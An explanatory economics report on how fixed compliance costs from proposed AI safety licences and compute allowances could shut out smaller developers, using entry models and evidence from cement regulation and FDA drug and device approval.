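# Fixed compliance costs of AI safety licensing as a barrier to entry for smaller developers

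## What would a compute licence require, and who counts as a smaller developer?

A licence is permission from a government to start an activity. It usually comes with conditions, and the government can usually revoke it. Governments license banks, airlines, power stations and drug makers. Since 2023, researchers, legislators and some AI companies have proposed similar licences for the most powerful AI models. A developer could train or release such a model only after meeting safety conditions such as testing, outside evaluation and protection against theft.

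Meeting those conditions costs money, and much of the cost has little to do with the developer's size. Testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon takes about as much work at a company with fifty staff as at one with five thousand. The part of the cost that does not grow with the firm or the model is the *fixed compliance cost*. A large company can spread it over a large budget, but a small one may be unable to pay it. If it cannot pay, the licence protects *incumbents*, the firms already established when the rule takes effect, from a rival that may have been no less safe. How far this would happen in AI depends first on what the licence requires and which small developers it covers.

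### Training compute, licences and allowances

A model's *training compute* is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train it. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. For language models, a common estimate is six times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data, times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) active for each token. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens with 37 billion active parameters, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

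A *compute licence* permits a developer to use more than a set amount of computing power for AI training. The state grants it only if the developer meets safety conditions. Compute is a convenient trigger because a developer can calculate it before training begins, when nobody knows for certain what the model will be able to do.

A *compute allowance* goes further by capping the total computing power that all developers in the country may use for AI and giving each developer a share. To tie the shares to safety, the state needs a way to measure use, such as reports from data centres, and a rule for setting each developer's share based on an assessment of its practices. Suppose the national cap is 10^28 FLOP a year and five developers start with equal shares of 2 × 10^27. An inspector finds one developer's security inadequate, and the state halves its allowance under the rule to 10^27 until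 it fixes the problem. The state can leave the other half unused or give it to the other four developers. If the state gives it to them, each developer gains from its rivals' failures, which doesn't happen under an ordinary licence. Basing the starting shares on past use would also favour incumbents before any inspections.

No American proposal described below sets up such a system in full. The closest is *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters. It would limit what companies do with their computing power, without capping the total. In one version, a company would have to spend at least 70% of its compute on running existing models for outside customers and at least 25% on safety research whose code and results it publishes, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. Outside auditors would check the split. The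 percentages would be the same for careful and careless companies. Another option does reward safety. Independent assessors would estimate the risk from each company's operations, and the company would have to stay under a ceiling, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. A company with better safeguards could then move faster. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that risk estimates are subjective and that a hostile government could use them to punish a company it disliked. An allowance that depended on safety practices would have the same weakness.

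### A licence to develop, and two substitutes for one

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) made the fullest early case for licensing. The white paper, whose contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, considered licences at two stages. A deployment licence would work like drug approval, requiring the developer to show that a finished model meets safety standards before releasing it widely. A development licence would come earlier, because models can be stolen before release and companies often use them internally long before releasing them. Its conditions might include adequate security against theft, a register of safety incidents, and a risk assessment before each new training run.

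This is close to a licence to train. Unlike a pure compute licence, it targets dangerous capability and uses large training compute only as a first way of finding models that might have it. Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities, and only where other regulation looked inadequate. They thought that applying it to the models of 2023 might have imposed burdens out of proportion to the danger. In the same proposal, they warned that regulation can strengthen incumbents and suggested subsidies to hold down compliance costs for smaller organisations.

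Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June 2026, would apply only to the largest developers and would not require them to get permission to train. They would have to test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that speeds up any of these. They would also have to publish their findings and submit to outside review. If a developer failed to meet a duty, or if the assessments showed a significant risk of catastrophe, an agency could seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. The framework suggests licensing evaluators rather than developers. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the accompanying comparison with aircraft, which must pass technical inspection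 before they go into service. An inspection of that kind checks the finished product, after training.

Five months later Anthropic's chief executive moved closer to a licence. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the whole frontier. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, gives the detail:

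- Companies would complete a risk assessment every time they began training a new frontier model or started using one internally.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models, and the government could block both public releases and internal training that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Evaluators inside each company would have roughly the access of an employee.
- A much stronger new model might have to sit out a waiting period before it could help to build its successors.
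- Legislation would moderate the rate at which capabilities advance across the industry.

With a power to block training, Amodei's scheme differs from a licence only in what happens by default. A licence makes the developer wait for the regulator's answer, while Amodei's scheme, as far as the outline goes, lets training proceed unless the government steps in. This may hardly matter to a large laboratory with good contacts in Washington, but it could matter a great deal to a small company at the back of a regulator's queue.

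In two further passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei proposes letting states go beyond the federal rules in most areas and says that obeying the rules would not protect a company from lawsuits. A developer could therefore face other legal costs on top of those of a federal licence.

### The duties

The June framework contains the most complete published list of the duties a licence would probably impose, although it is not itself a licence. The table lists these duties, followed by Amodei's embedded evaluators. A *covered developer* is one to which a given law or proposal applies, and an *independent evaluator* is an outside body that tests a developer's models or reviews its risk assessments.

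| Duty | What the developer must do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish and follow a document on how it evaluates each danger and makes decisions about its models; name the responsible officer | Once, then updates, with yearly certification |
| System card | Publish test methods, results, capabilities and limits of a model | At general release of a model that is materially more capable, or has materially weaker safeguards, than earlier ones |
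| Risk report | Assess the danger that remains across all its models after safeguards, including significantly riskier models in internal use | At least every six months |
| Independent evaluation | Give an evaluator the unredacted reports and the most capable models; the evaluator publishes a review | Regularly, starting within six months of the law |
| Security programme | Protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), computing infrastructure and internal processes against outsiders and insiders | Continuously |
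| Penetration testing | Have testers attack its own defences, and tell the agency what kinds of weakness they find | Regularly |
| Incident reports | Tell the agency about stolen weights, loss of control and similar events | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Embedded evaluators | Give outside evaluators roughly employee-like access | Continuously |

Some of these duties are demanding. Anthropic wants a risk report twice a year that lets a reader follow most of the reasoning from public information and reach a similar conclusion. The evaluator must have no financial interest in the developer and may publish criticism freely, except for confidential details. Anthropic admits that the supply of such evaluators is not yet mature.

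### No licence in the United States, but permission all the same

The United States has no formal licence for AI training or release. The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June, set up a voluntary scheme. Developers may give the government access to a new frontier model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, according to *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement" under the scheme, in a clause quoted in UPI's *Trump signs voluntary executive order on artificial intelligence*.

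Within a fortnight the government was deciding who could use particular models anyway. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 13 June that the government had imposed export controls on Anthropic's new Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security, and that the company had switched both off for all customers. On 26 June the government let Mythos 5 return for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The same day OpenAI announced that only customers approved by the administration, about 20 of them, could use its new GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes the Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan's objection: "No law. No process. No oversight." The investor David Sacks, a Trump ally and formerly his AI adviser, also objected, warning in Axios' *AI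 access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that restricting access departed from a strategy of winning through innovation.

A week later another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, who was about to leave his post, told the *Financial Times* that "There will not be an FDA for AI", referring to the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026) also reports his reason, which concerns fixed costs: an agency that made developers hire a team of lawyers before releasing a model would slow progress. The June restrictions, though, show that a developer can face the delay and negotiation of a licence without the published criteria or right of appeal that a statute might provide.

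Congress has not filled the gap. Senate negotiators had drafted a bill by mid-September that would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), but their talks had stalled two weeks later (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, but the president could still veto any bill they pass.

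### Three kinds of smaller developer

A "smaller developer" here means one whose training budget is well below those of the leading laboratories. These organisations have little else in common, and a licence would affect them differently.

Some smaller developers are well-funded challengers near the frontier. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in July 2025, before it had released a product. Companies like this intend to train very large models, so they would probably need a licence themselves. They can afford lawyers and security staff, but would have to pay for them before earning much revenue.

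Mid-sized laboratories work with far less, and many of them release open weights, which anyone can download and run. DeepSeek put the cost of the final V3 training run at $5.6 million, assuming each chip rents for $2 per hour. That figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, so it is not what a newcomer would have to spend to get the same result. A *training budget* can mean either the final run or the whole research effort, and the choice greatly affects comparisons with compliance costs. Some licence conditions also fit open weights badly. A laboratory that plans to publish its weights has reason to guard them only until release, and afterwards it cannot restrict the model's use if a regulator asks.

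Smaller developers also include start-ups, universities and ordinary firms that adapt models trained by others. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues turned an existing open model into a better reasoner with 1,000 training examples and 26 minutes on 16 chips, which is about seven chip-hours, or tens of dollars at ordinary rental prices. No plausible compute threshold would cover such work. But these developers depend on what larger companies release, so licensing could still affect them through higher prices, later releases or fewer open models. In late June 2026, for example, a start-up could build on GPT-5.6 only if it was an approved customer, even though there was no licence for it to apply for.

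### Fixed or variable, once or every year, money or time

The duties in the table carry both fixed and variable costs. Writing a safety framework or devising a test for biological risk is almost entirely a fixed cost. Security is partly fixed, since even a small laboratory needs access controls and someone to monitor them, and partly variable, because more sites and staff need more protection. Tests also tend to need more computing power as models get larger. System cards fall between fixed and variable because their cost recurs with each qualifying release, whatever the model's size. A laboratory that releases several small models can therefore pay more for them than one that releases a single large model.

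Building a secure development environment is largely a *one-off* cost, while risk reports, certification and penetration tests are *recurring* costs. Much of the one-off spending is also a *sunk cost*, meaning the developer cannot recover it by leaving the market. A newcomer whose business fails can resell its chips but not its risk assessments.

Delay also costs money. A developer must keep paying salaries and data-centre rent while a finished model earns nothing, and the model may be out of date by the time it is released. Mythos 5 was offline for two weeks before even a limited group regained access. Negotiation also took up senior staff's time. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) describes Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown going through the models' behaviour line by line with government specialists. Anthropic is large enough to spare a co-founder for this, but the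 same meetings would occupy a tenth of the staff at a ten-person start-up.

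## Why does a fixed cost weigh more on a small firm?

A fixed cost F, spread over an output of q units, adds F/q to the cost of each unit. Suppose a licence costs every developer $10 million a year, and developers sell text at $2 per million tokens. A developer that sells 10 trillion tokens a year has to recover $1 per million tokens, which is half its revenue. A developer that sells 1,000 trillion has to recover one cent per million, or half a percent of its revenue.

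The small developer can't add a dollar to its price, because its customers would move to the larger one. Both firms owe the same $10 million licence fee however much they sell, so the fee affects whether they should be in the business at all, but not the best price for either to charge. The useful question is therefore how many firms a market can support when each has to cover the fee.

### How many firms a market can hold

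A standard tool for this is the Cournot model, in which each firm chooses how much to produce and the price depends on the total. Let the price be P = a − bQ, where Q is the output of all firms together, a is the price at which nobody buys, and b is the amount by which each extra unit lowers the price. Every firm pays c per unit plus a fixed cost F. The number of firms then follows in four steps:

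1. Each firm picks the output q that maximises (P − c)q − F, taking the others' output as given. With n identical firms, each produces (a − c)/(b(n + 1)).
2. At that output the price exceeds the unit cost by (a − c)/(n + 1).
3. Multiplying the two, each firm earns (a − c)²/(b(n + 1)²) before it pays F.
4. New firms keep entering until those earnings only just cover F.

Setting the earnings equal to F and solving for n gives

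n = (a − c)/√(bF) − 1.

The quantity (a − c)²/b measures the size of the market in money, and a monopolist would earn a quarter of it. In the table, the number of firms, n, can be fractional, and earnings and costs are totals over a firm's lifetime.

| Market size, (a − c)²/b | Entry cost before the rule | Added compliance cost | Firms before | Firms after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $10 million | 9 | 8.95 |
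| $100 billion | $1 billion | $3 billion | 9 | 4 |
| $1 billion | $10 million | $10 million | 9 | 6.1 |

The same $10 million compliance cost barely changes the number of firms in the first market but removes about three of the nine in the last. The effect depends on the size of the compliance cost relative to the existing entry cost. Because n + 1 is inversely proportional to the square root of F, a 1% rise in F lowers n + 1 by only about half a percent.

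The number of firms must be whole, so it falls in steps as the fixed cost F rises. The $100 billion market supports exactly nine firms for any F between about $826 million and $1 billion. Within that range, an extra $10 million would usually change nothing, but roughly one time in seventeen it would raise F above $1 billion and reduce the number of firms to eight.

The direction of the result holds under much more general assumptions than a straight-line demand curve. *Comparative statics in Cournot free entry equilibrium* (Corchón and Fradera, 2002) proves that a higher fixed cost never increases the number of firms or their total output, and never reduces the output of each remaining firm. Compliance costs therefore tend to leave a market with fewer and larger firms.

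Having fewer firms is not necessarily bad. In this model free entry brings in too many, because each new firm pays F again, partly to win customers from the others. With F at $1 billion, nine firms enter, but the total benefit to buyers and producers would be largest with between three and four. Compliance costs are an expensive way to reduce the number, though. If F rises to $4 billion, the total benefit falls from $40.5 billion to $32 billion, because the four remaining firms spend $16 billion between them on fixed costs. The extra safety would have to be worth at least $8.5 billion to make up for this. The model also leaves out innovation, which may be the main reason to want more AI developers.

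### How incumbents can come out ahead

So far no firm gains from a higher F, because the firms are identical and free entry, with n continuous, leaves them all with zero profit. A fixed cost that every firm bears can give incumbents an advantage only if they differ from entrants in some way.

Sunk costs favour incumbents even without special treatment. A firm that spent $1 billion to enter can't get the money back, so it ignores that sum when deciding whether to stay, while a newcomer must expect to earn back its entry cost. Suppose nine firms are already in the $100 billion market when a licence raises the cost of entering from $1 billion to $4 billion. A tenth firm would have entered once the market grew to $121 billion, but now it waits until the market reaches $484 billion, when each incumbent earns $4.84 billion before fixed costs. A licence that adds only $10 million delays the tenth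 firm until the market reaches $122.2 billion, which takes about five more days if the market doubles every year.

Exemptions for existing firms widen the gap. Ryan (2012), in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, mentions a 1977 American rule that required companies to obtain costly permits before building a new plant or substantially modifying an old one. An incumbent could avoid the permit by leaving its plant alone, but a newcomer had to build one. Ryan thinks the rule probably created a barrier to entry. A licence that covered new AI models but let developers keep selling old ones would work in much the same way.

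Incumbents may also try to shape the rules. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler proposed that every industry with enough political power will seek to control entry. He argued that an industry would prefer this to cash because a subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it, whereas a limit on entry keeps the gains among existing firms. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airlines to start since the board was created in 1938. In interstate trucking, the number of licensed carriers kept falling even though truckers filed more than 5,000 applications a year for new certificates.

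Stigler's evidence was thin, and he himself called it illustrative. According to an essay in ProMarket, the United States later scrapped much of this kind of regulation in the 1970s and early 1980s, including in trucking and airlines. Incumbents can have a strong interest in barriers without being able to keep them. Critics of AI licensing often suspect the large laboratories of wanting such barriers too, but the theory can show only that this motive would make sense.

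Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when a dominant firm competing with many small ones gains from a measure that raises everyone's costs. The measure makes the small firms produce less, so the dominant firm can charge more for what it already sells. It gains if that price rise exceeds the increase in its own average cost. This condition is easier to meet when buyers cut back less in response to higher prices. Unlike selling at a loss to drive rivals out, the strategy requires no period of losses, and it benefits the dominant firm even if every rival survives. Salop and Scheffman give a mandatory product standard as an example, because it may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

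Their formal condition concerns the cost of producing one more unit, which a fixed compliance cost does not change. Hviid and Olczak (2015) cover fixed costs in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, and their result is stronger in one respect. They show that a firm can profit from raising everyone's fixed costs even if its own rise by as much as its rivals' or by more. In the $100 billion market, for example, nine firms break even when F is exactly $1 billion. If F rises by $10 million, one firm has to leave. The other eight then each earn about $1.23 billion before the fixed cost and about $225 million after it, a gain of more than twenty times the added cost.

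Hviid and Olczak prove that a firm can profit from a higher fixed cost that drives rivals out whenever profit per firm falls quickly as the first few rivals arrive and more slowly after that, as it does in most standard models of competition among a few firms. The firm that lobbies for the higher cost gains only if it stays in the market. They argue that its lobbying signals that it will stay, since a firm is unlikely to campaign for a cost it planned to avoid by leaving. They assume that firms can avoid the fixed cost by leaving. If much of the cost is sunk, rivals may prefer to stay and lose money for a while, so a one-off licensing cost is better at keeping newcomers out than at driving existing firms away.

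### When the state caps computing power

In the cases so far, a successful small firm can grow until the fixed cost is small relative to its sales. A national cap on AI computing power prevents that growth unless the firm obtains a larger compute allowance.

Suppose the country's total computing power earns a margin (revenue minus variable costs) of M a year, and each developer has annual fixed costs of F. A developer with a share s of the total earns sM, so it can cover its fixed costs only if s is at least F/M. If M is $50 billion and F, including compliance, is $500 million, the smallest viable share is 1%, or 10^26 FLOP a year under a national cap of 10^28. This minimum matters for penalties as well as for entry. If the regulator halves the allowance of a developer with 20% of the total because its security is weak, that developer loses half its margin but can still cover its fixed costs.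 The same penalty for the same lapse would cut a developer with 1.5% to 0.75%, which is too little to cover its fixed costs.

However, M is not constant. A cap makes AI services scarcer, which raises their price and therefore the margin on each unit of computing power. The next table uses the earlier demand curve, with a market size of $100 billion and a fixed cost of $1 billion. It assumes that output is proportional to computing power and that developers use their whole allowance. The first column gives output under the cap as a percentage of the amount customers would buy if the price equaled the unit cost.

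| Output under the cap | Total margin, M | Smallest viable share | Most developers that could cover F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $9 billion | 11.1% | 9 |
| 60% | $24 billion | 4.2% | 24 |
| 50% | $25 billion | 4% | 25 |
| 20% | $16 billion | 6.3% | 16 |
| 10% | $9 billion | 11.1% | 9 |

The first row matches the uncapped market with nine firms. Tightening the cap from there lets the market support more developers, because scarcity raises the price and so helps firms cover the cost of compliance. Once the cap falls below 50%, the loss of output outweighs the higher price and the market supports fewer developers again. Buyers bear the cost throughout, and in the second row they pay four times the margin per unit that they pay in the first.

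Whether small developers receive viable shares then depends on politics, which doesn't always favour large firms. When the United States rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input and the largest 3.8%. Stigler thought this was typical, because small firms have more influence over government decisions than over markets. If developers could trade allowances, a small one could also expand by buying more. Trading would tend to move computing power to whoever could use it most profitably, but Ryan warns that trading pollution permits can make market power worse.

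### Compliance costs across American firms

The smallest firms don't spend the largest share of their budgets on compliance, as they would if fixed costs dominated regulation in general. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) measured what employers pay staff to comply with rules of all kinds. They used a government survey of about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014, which records each workplace's staff numbers and pay in more than 800 occupations.

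The researchers searched 19,636 descriptions of work tasks for words such as "regulation" and removed the false matches by hand, which left 829 compliance tasks. They then estimated the share of each occupation's work that these tasks make up and multiplied it by wages. Compliance officers had the highest share, at 34%. On the strictest definition of compliance, the average firm spends 1.34% of its wage bill on it.

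The share of wages that firms spend on compliance rises with size up to about 500 employees, where it is some 47% higher than in the smallest firms. Above that size it falls, but the share near the peak is only 18% higher than in the largest firms, so the largest still spend a larger share than the smallest. The pattern is clear in finance and retail and weaker in manufacturing. It also holds within occupations. In 14 million job advertisements, medium-sized firms asked for more regulatory skills than small or large firms did for the same kind of job.

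The hump seems to have two causes. Many American rules exempt small firms or treat them lightly, so a growing firm takes on new duties as it passes each threshold. To check whether small firms might instead be ignoring rules because inspectors rarely visit, Trebbi and colleagues separated tasks that respond to changes in the rules from tasks that respond to changes in the number of enforcement staff. The first group accounted for 97% of the difference between the smallest firms and those near the peak, and the second for almost none. The decline past the peak seems to come from fixed costs. Large firms hand compliance to specialists, who do it more cheaply per employee, and specialists' share of compliance spending almost triples between firms with 50 employees and firms with 5,000.

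This should worry some AI start-ups more than it reassures them. Small firms have light costs because the rules exempt them, usually based on headcount or a similar measure. A compute licence would depend on training runs, so a company with 60 staff and $2 billion to spend on chips could immediately enter the strictest tier, with none of the usual exemptions and too few people to staff a compliance department. Among the developers that a licence fully covered, the burden relative to size would probably be highest for the smallest and fall as size increased.

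The study is also a weak test of barriers to entry. Trebbi and colleagues counted the running costs of existing firms but not the one-off cost of learning the rules and building a system to comply with them. Companies that looked at the rules and never started don't appear in the data. To detect them, economists have to compare how often firms enter a market before and after a rule changes.

### Cement makers and the Clean Air Act

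Ryan studied Portland cement, the powder that binds concrete. Cement is costly to transport, so the United States has many regional markets, and the typical one has only four producers. In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require operating permits for existing plants and an extra round of environmental certification for new ones. Emission standards for cement came 12 years later. During the 1990s, the law therefore raised the cost of entering the market without changing the cost of making cement. This is about as close to a pure fixed cost as real regulation comes.

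In Ryan's data, which cover 1980 to 1998, 15 plants entered the industry before the change and four after it. Nobody publishes what it costs a firm to enter, so Ryan modelled how firms decide to enter, expand and leave, and looked for the costs that would make their observed choices the most profitable. His estimate of the average sunk cost of entry rose 22%, from $183 million before 1990 to $223 million afterwards. The estimated costs of expanding a plant and of leaving the industry showed no statistically significant change. The estimated cost of shrinking a plant did rise, but in both periods it was so high that firms would almost never cut their capacity by much.

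The industry put the cost of the new certification at $5 million to $10 million. Ryan's estimate of the rise in entry costs is several times larger, and it could include the effects of delay or the risk of refusal, which would not appear on an invoice. It could also include causes unrelated to the law, since he compares one period with another and has no comparison group of unregulated cement makers. With a standard error of $21 million, the true rise could plausibly be anywhere from about $2 million to $85 million, a range that includes the industry's figure. The finding that regulation raised the cost of entry is fairly well supported, but it is much less certain that the increase was several times the industry's estimate.

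Ryan then simulated markets under the old and new entry costs. In a market that started with no producers, the higher cost hurt everyone, and producers' profits fell by about a quarter because all of them had to pay it. In a market with two established producers, the average number of firms over time fell from about 3.6 to 3.3. Buyers lost about $63 million, while producers as a group gained 4.2%. He estimates that buyers and producers across the country together lost at least $810 million, not counting any benefit from cleaner air.

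The largest incumbent gained the most, at 6%, or $33 million. It would have profited from the law as long as its own operating permit cost less than $33 million, and the industry estimated that a permit would cost $5 million to $10 million.

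## Did drug and device approval keep small companies out?

A drug company needs approval for every new drug, while a cement company needs a permit for each plant, which lasts for decades. Gathering the evidence for a drug's approval can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. People on both sides of the AI licensing debate use drug approval as a comparison, as Krishnan did when he ruled out an "FDA for AI". Economists have been studying drug approval's effect on competition since the early 1970s.

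### What a company must do to sell a new drug

In the United States, a new drug goes through five steps:

1. The company tests it in the laboratory and on animals. It then sends the FDA the results and a plan for human trials, and waits 30 days in case the agency objects.
2. In phase 1, a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, take the drug so that researchers can study its safety and find a tolerable dose.
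3. In phase 2, up to several hundred patients take it, and researchers look for signs that it works.
4. In phase 3, researchers compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment, usually in hundreds or thousands of patients.
5. The company applies for approval, and the FDA reviews the evidence, usually within about a year.

A small company needs as many patients in a phase 3 trial as a large company testing the same drug, because the number depends on statistics. Suppose the existing treatment helps 50% of patients and the company believes its drug helps 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about 385 patients on each treatment. Expected sales don't change that number either, so the cost of the trial is fixed for each product. The FDA's fee for a full application, a little over $4 million, is minor by comparison, and the agency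 often waives it for a small company's first drug.

A large company with twenty drugs in development has to pay for twenty sets of trials, so it can't spread the cost of one approval over all of them, but it is less likely to end up with no approved drug. *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* (Grabowski and Vernon, 1977) reports that fewer than one in ten of the drugs that entered human trials after 1962 reached the market. The odds today are similar. At one in ten, a company with a single drug has a 10% chance of approval, while a company with twenty unrelated drugs has an 88% chance of at least one. The large company can also pay for the next trial out of current sales, while the small one has to persuade outsiders to fund it, and they know less about the drug than its own scientists do.

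Estimates of the cost of developing a new drug range from under $200 million to more than $2 billion, mainly because they include different costs. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya and colleagues, 2024) puts the average cost of developing one successful drug at $173 million in 2018 dollars. Including drugs that fail raises this to $516 million. Adding the cost of capital, the return investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited, raises it to $879 million. *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* (DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen, 2016) puts the cost at $2.6 billion in 2013 dollars, or $1.4 billion before the cost of capital. That study used confidential data from ten drug companies and a cost of capital of 10.5% a year, at which $100 million spent ten years before approval counts as $271 million.

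A start-up with one drug has to raise something like the lowest of these figures. The higher ones are closer to what the industry must earn on each success to stay in business. None is a pure compliance cost, because companies would do some testing even if no regulator required it. Economists have looked at what happened when the rules changed to find out how much approval itself adds.

### The 1962 amendments

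From 1938, American companies had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, but they could sell it if the agency did not act within 60 days. Then thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly outside the United States, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Congress responded in 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris amendments, which required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, gave the FDA control over human trials, and barred companies from selling a drug until the agency approved it.

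Companies introduced about 42 drugs with a new active ingredient each year from 1951 to 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, the economist Sam Peltzman (1973) tried to work out how many there would have been without the amendments. He estimated how the supply of new drugs had responded to demand between 1948 and 1962, using measures such as the number of prescriptions, and projected that relationship forward. The projection showed no decline, so he attributed "all of the observed difference" to the amendments.

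Peltzman also checked whether the missing drugs were ineffective ones, which the law was supposed to stop. According to Grabowski's *Drug Regulation and Innovation* (1976), Peltzman found that at most about 10% of new drugs had been ineffective before 1962, and that experts judged the proportion to be roughly the same afterwards. The FDA replied that the decline in new drugs was concentrated in those of little medical value. Grabowski doubted this because the average new drug won about the same share of prescriptions in both periods.

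A more serious weakness of Peltzman's method is that his model contains only demand, so it counts anything that made drugs harder to discover or more expensive to test as an effect of the law. FDA officials argued that researchers had used up the easier discoveries in the 1950s. Toxicologists had also developed better and more expensive tests, which companies might have adopted without the law. The economist Stanley Lebergott told a Senate hearing that even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing", thalidomide would have made doctors and drug companies more cautious.

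A comparison with Britain helps separate these causes. British companies worked with the same science, and thalidomide had harmed British children, but Britain did not require proof that drugs worked until 1971. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, compared the number of new drugs that each country's industry produced per dollar of research. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, that number fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. They assumed that regulation caused none of the British decline and that America would have had the same decline without the amendments. On those assumptions, the amendments multiplied the cost of a new American drug by between 1.8 and 2.3, which was more than a third of the total increase.

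Peltzman was therefore right about the direction of the effect but probably wrong to attribute the whole effect to the law. Grabowski and colleagues' estimate may be too low, because Britain introduced safety reviews in 1963 and British companies that sold in America had to meet American rules. But the British figures cover only two years before the amendments, so an unusual year could distort the comparison. If the estimate is about right, regulation accounted for roughly half the cost of a new drug in the late 1960s.

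### Which drug companies lost

Grabowski and Vernon counted the companies still producing new drugs. In the table, a company's innovation is measured by the sales of its new drugs in their first three years. The four largest companies are those with the highest total drug sales.

| Period | New drugs | Companies with at least one | Four largest companies' share of innovation | Their share of all drug sales |
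|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–61 | 233 | 51 | 24.0% | 26.5% |
| 1962–66 | 93 | 34 | 25.0% | 24.0% |
| 1967–71 | 76 | 23 | 48.7% | 26.1% |

The fall from 51 to 23 companies is weak evidence about the effect of size, because fewer companies will have a new drug in any period with fewer new drugs. The four largest companies' share of innovation, in the fourth column, is stronger evidence. It almost doubled while their share of sales hardly changed. The change came only in the third period, which is consistent with a law that affected drugs at the start of a development process lasting years. But the sample is only 76 drugs, and a few big sellers could account for much of the change.

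Large companies with foreign subsidiaries could also earn money and gain experience by selling a drug abroad while they waited for the FDA. In 1960–62, only about a tenth of the American-discovered drugs that reached the British market went on sale there before they did in the United States. By 1972–74, about two thirds did. A small company could license its drug to a foreign partner, but finding one and agreeing terms also cost money.

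Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, tested the effect of company size directly. He again used British trends to separate the FDA's effect from other causes, but this time he divided American companies by research spending. The smaller companies suffered what he called "devastating reductions" in research productivity. The largest had only moderate losses, and they apparently gained more from weaker competition than they lost in research productivity. Hviid and Olczak's theory predicts this pattern, and Ryan found it in the cement industry. However, Thomas measured research output rather than the number of companies founded, so his result is better evidence of how small companies fared than of how many never started.

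### When the FDA relaxed the rules for devices

Medical devices provide cleaner evidence, because the FDA has changed the rules for some types but not for similar ones. It sorts devices into three classes. Companies generally have to run clinical trials and obtain full approval to sell a Class III device, the riskiest kind. For a Class II device, they usually have to show only that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and for Class I they generally just register. In a survey of 204 mostly young companies, getting through the process cost an average of $75 million for Class III and $24 million for Class II.

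Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied 12 device types, including daily-wear soft contact lenses, that the FDA moved from Class III to Class II on its own initiative. He compared them with similar types whose class did not change. The comparison is fairly convincing because the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand and companies found the timing of the changes hard to predict.

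The number of companies submitting their first device of any kind rose by 600%, from about one a decade for each device type to about seven. Established companies also moved into the reclassified types, though their numbers rose less. Submissions rose by about 850% among companies with the least experience of FDA reviews and by about 50% among those with the most, though the inexperienced companies' lower starting point exaggerates the contrast. Some of the early rise came from products that companies already had on the shelf or were selling in Europe. Patent filings, a better sign of new research, rose more slowly but stayed high.

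In Rogers's data, a company's size is unrelated to its experience with the FDA. Small companies and inexperienced ones both gained more than others, which suggests that money and knowledge of the approval process are separate obstacles. A well-funded newcomer could still lack that knowledge.

Most of the entrants were independent companies. Rogers looked at 20 new makers of spinal implants that appeared after the FDA relaxed the rules for one type in 2008. Only one was a subsidiary, and larger companies bought two of the 20 over the next 13 years. *Peltzman Revisited* finds a similar response in the market for generic drugs, which are copies of medicines whose patents have expired. It links lower regulatory barriers after 2017 to significantly more entry and lower prices. It also finds that easier copying discourages the development of new drugs, but that this loss is smaller than the gain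 to consumers.

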